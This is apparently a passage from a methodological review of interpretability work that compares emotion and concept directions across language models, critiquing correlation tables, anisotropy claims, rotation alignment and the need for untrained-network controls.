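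The same approach works for agreement between methods. Each model has a list with one agreement score per concept instead of a table of cosines between concepts. In Herbster and colleagues' data, the probe and the difference of means agreed more closely for compassion than for honesty in both models, although the honesty score differed between the models. Establishing a pattern would take more than two concepts, but several dozen could be enough.

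### Emotions in twelve small models

Jeong compared 21 emotion concepts, including "neutral", in twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models came from six families, with one base and one instruction-tuned model from each. Every model read the same short passages about people feeling each emotion. Jeong recorded the activation at the last token, averaged it over the passages for each emotion and subtracted the average of all 21 means.

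Among the instruction-tuned models from five of the families, Spearman correlations between the tables ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.83. The highest was between two generations of Llama, which Jeong counts as separate families. Within each family, the correlation between the base and instruction-tuned models' tables was between 0.92 and 0.99.

The 210 cosines in a table are not independent, because each emotion appears in 20 of them. Jeong therefore rejects the usual p-values (although one figure still includes a value of about 10⁻⁵⁰) and compares each pair of models with the other pairs. But those pairs are related too, so they don't show how much correlation to expect by chance. Shuffling the concept labels in one table gives an estimate of that. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) uses this method on tables of steering vectors from two related domains.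 In one case, the correlation was 0.33, which was 3.5 standard deviations above the mean for shuffled labels. This suggests that chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.09. Correlations of 0.74 and above would be far outside a spread of that size.

The correlation between two models' tables can be well above chance because the same texts were used for both. If the passages about fear happen to be set at night and those about guilt in an office, the directions will partly represent night and offices, which can raise the correlation. Using different passages for each model would remove this source of agreement. Comparing tables built from separate halves of the passages within one model would then give a ceiling for the correlation between models.

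The choice of method can matter more than the choice of model. For two of the models, Jeong also built emotion directions from stories each model wrote. The correlation between the reading and writing tables was 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B, much lower than the correlations between different models using the same method. The two methods also differed in layer, token position and reference texts, so we can't attribute the whole gap to reading versus writing.

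#### The outlier

Gemma-3 1B does not fit the pattern. Its base version had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with all the other models, including its own instruction-tuned version. The instruction-tuned version had correlations of 0.53 to 0.63 with the instruction-tuned models from the other five families.

Jeong attributes this to anisotropy, measured as the average cosine similarity between activations for 20 neutral sentences. Anisotropy ranged from 0.491 in the instruction-tuned Mistral to 0.997 in the base Gemma. Jeong recommends treating comparisons as unreliable when it exceeds 0.95, but this measure mainly reflects the activations' shared mean, which is removed by subtracting the average of the 21 emotions.

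Uneven variance is a more likely cause. For n unit vectors whose squared cosines average m, the effective dimension is n / (1 + (n − 1)m). The cosines in the base Gemma's table have a standard deviation of 0.333, so its 21 directions occupy at most about 6 effective dimensions. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the standard deviation is 0.093, which gives an effective dimension of about 17 if the average cosine is close to zero. The maximum is 20 because the centred directions add up to zero. Jeong's paper contradicts itself. It describes a large spread of cosines as a sign that a model distinguishes the emotions well, but also describes the model with the largest spread as the least developed.

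The low correlations are similar whichever model one compares with the base Gemma because the other tables are nearly alike. Any table that differs from one of them will differ from most of them by about the same amount, so the similarity doesn't support Jeong's additional argument that the correlations must be noise. Numerical error remains possible, since the base Gemma's activations became undefined from about layer 12 in 16-bit arithmetic. Jeong used layer 9 and suggests repeating the measurement at higher precision. Standardising the coordinates before computing the directions would test the other explanation.

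The rule for choosing layers is another weakness. Jeong chose the layer where the 21 centred directions had the lowest average cosine, reasoning that the emotions are best separated there. But when centred directions all have the same length, their average cosine is always −1/20, however they are arranged. The average therefore depends mainly on differences in length, not on how well a layer separates the emotions.

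#### Is it model size?

Jeong reports that anisotropy falls with model size across twelve models (rank correlation −0.82, p = 0.001). However, each family has only one size, and the two versions within a family are so similar that they hardly count as separate observations.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Anisotropy, base | Anisotropy, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 1.0 | 0.997 | 0.982 |
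| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.830 | 0.848 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | 0.854 | 0.808 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.649 | 0.627 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7.0 | 0.532 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.0 | 0.642 | 0.680 |

If we average the two versions and use one value per family, the correlation is still −0.83, but the exact p-value rises to 0.06. Without Gemma, the correlation is −0.70 and the p-value is 0.23. The closest thing to a comparison within one family is between the two Llama generations. From 3 to 8 billion parameters, anisotropy hardly changed in the base models (0.649 to 0.642) but rose in the instruction-tuned ones (0.627 to 0.680). Size may still matter, but we can't separate its effect from other differences between families with these data.

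The spread of the cosines correlates more strongly with model size. With one value per family, the correlation is −0.94 (p = 0.02), or −0.90 without Gemma (p = 0.08). This correlation has the same confound, and the Llama models again show no consistent change.

Larger models' tables weren't clearly more alike either. Excluding Gemma from both groups, the mean correlation was 0.825 for the three pairs of models below 4 billion parameters and 0.838 for the seven pairs with at least one larger model.

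A larger study also found a weak relation with size, although it measured something different. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) examined how the activation for a word shifts when the prompt changes in 23 base models from six families, and compared each model's pattern of shifts with that of Qwen2.5-32B. Similarity to this reference model correlated at 0.78 with MMLU scores but only 0.31 with size, which was not significant. With a second measure, the correlations were 0.81 with MMLU scores and 0.67 with size. Family could matter too, because six of the 23 models belong to the same family as the reference.

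### A thousand concepts in three models

Scherbakov and colleagues applied the same method to their 1,036 story-based directions, which give 536,130 cosines per model. They compared Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-2-9b-it at the same fractional depths in the middle third of each model. For each pair of models, they plotted Spearman's correlation, Pearson's correlation and the root-mean-square difference between cosines. They describe agreement as strong at all these depths. Agreement between Qwen and Llama improved in later layers as the root-mean-square difference fell.

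Including the error was a good choice, because it would have revealed a change like 0.5 + 0.5c. The average cosines within groups of related concepts also suggest that the values themselves carry over between these models.

| Group of concepts | Number | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation and compromise | 29 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Getting it right | 29 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
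| Honesty and owning up | 42 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Warmth and care | 67 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Admitting you don't know | 36 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Optimism and progress | 42 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Checking carefully | 69 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Rules and hierarchy | 38 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Fairness and openness | 52 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Asking and clarifying | 27 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
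| Control and dominance | 74 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Hiding and deflecting | 45 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Bending the rules | 34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Caution and safety | 56 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Creativity and imagination | 63 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

Random sets of the same sizes average about 0.07. No two models differ by more than 0.07 in any row, so here a cosine in one model is a fair guide to the cosine in another. The three models are similar in size and processed the same stories under the same procedure. These conditions favour similar cosines much more than those in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison. Qwen's values exceed Llama's in 14 of the 15 rows, perhaps partly because Scherbakov and colleagues found the groups by clustering Qwen's directions.

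They also took each concept's cosines with the other 1,035 concepts and correlated this profile between models. The median correlation was 0.987, and nine in ten concepts were above 0.967. Procedural concepts, such as giving an exact closed-form solution (0.868), were among the least reproducible.

These correlations may be weak evidence that the models agree on fine distinctions. In Qwen, the 1,036 directions have an effective dimension of only about 10, and six broad themes account for 64 per cent of their squared length. The strongest theme separates good from bad, for instance earning trust from breaking it. All six themes also appear in the other two models. Two models could have highly correlated tables even if they shared only these themes. Removing the six themes from every direction and correlating the cosines between what remains would show how much else the models have in common.

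Similar tables also don't mean that the directions affect the output in the same way. Scherbakov and colleagues listed the 20 words that each direction promotes most in each model. For the same concept in two models, only about 3 per cent of the words in the combined list were shared, compared with 0.1 per cent for different concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues suggest that one of the three models can stand in for the others for broad questions about which concepts are close together. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't extend to agreement between methods, because all these directions are differences of means.

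### Rotating one model onto another

One can also fit a rotation from one model's space to the other's and then compare directions by their cosine, instead of comparing tables. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 25 vision models and 19 language models. It reduces each model's activations to the 500 dimensions with the most variance, whitens them and fits one rotation (or reflection) per pair of models. For models of different width, Son and colleagues avoid this reduction by mapping the narrower space into the wider one with a matrix that preserves lengths and angles.

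The rotation must be fitted on different inputs from those used in the comparison. A rotation can map any set of 21 perpendicular vectors exactly onto any other such set, even if the labels are wrong. Directions for 21 emotions are often close to perpendicular, so a rotation fitted to them would produce high cosines even if the models had nothing in common. Shang and colleagues fitted each rotation on 10,000 matched items and tested it on other items.

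They represented each concept by the average activation over its examples and compared differences between concepts, such as dog minus cat. After rotation, the average cosine between matching differences was 0.91 for pairs of language models, 0.73 for pairs of vision models and 0.49 for mixed pairs.

These values depend on the number of dimensions and the type of map. For differences between single captions in language models, the average was 0.84 with 20 or 100 dimensions but 0.73 with 500. In simulated data with a true similarity of 0.3, a rotation gave 0.295, a rotation with a separate scale for each dimension gave 0.36, and an unrestricted linear map gave 0.40. The cosine of 0.91 is therefore comparable only with results from the same number of dimensions and type of map, and not with cosines in a model's original coordinates.

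#### Why untrained networks are needed

Shang and colleagues computed two other quantities with the same rotations. Below, aᵢ and bᵢ are the aligned activations of models A and B on input i.

| Measure | Formula | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between inputs | cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ) | Near 0 |
| Offset between models | cos(aᵢ − bᵢ, aⱼ − bⱼ) | As high as in trained ones |
| Same input in both models | cos(aᵢ, bᵢ) | Not the control measure |

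The offset measure was between 0.87 and 0.96 in all conditions. Networks with random weights scored just as high, so these scores alone are not strong evidence that the models are related in a consistent way.

Shang and colleagues add each model's mean back after the rotation, so every offset contains the same vector, the difference between the two means. In 500 whitened dimensions, the rest of an offset between unrelated models has an average squared length of 1,000. If the difference between the means has a squared length of 10,000, the cosine between two offsets is about 10,000/11,000, or 0.91, even though the models are otherwise unrelated. Differences between inputs don't have this problem, because each model's mean cancels.

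The means also affect the third measure, which averaged only 0.36 for concepts in language models. Shang and colleagues conclude from the gap between this and the 0.91 that models share the directions between inputs but not their positions. Without the means, the two measures should be about equal, because for two inputs chosen independently, the average dot product between differences is twice that between positions, and the average squared lengths also double, so the factor of two cancels. Most of the gap therefore comes from adding the means back.

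Correlations between tables also need an untrained control, which shuffling the labels doesn't replace. A network with random weights still gives similar activations to texts that share many words, so two such networks could produce similar tables from the same stories. Shuffling the labels would break this match, so the test would correctly detect a relation, but that relation would come from the texts rather than anything the models had learned.

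The story-based directions do face this risk. Scherbakov and colleagues found that simple word counts could separate the two sides of a typical contrast almost perfectly, with a median probability of 0.986 of ranking a pair of English stories correctly. Hu and colleagues found that alignment between models collapsed when they scrambled the context around each word, which is some evidence against such an explanation in their own data. For the 1,036 concepts, the direct test would be to run the same stories through untrained copies of the three models and see how close the profile correlations come to 0.987.
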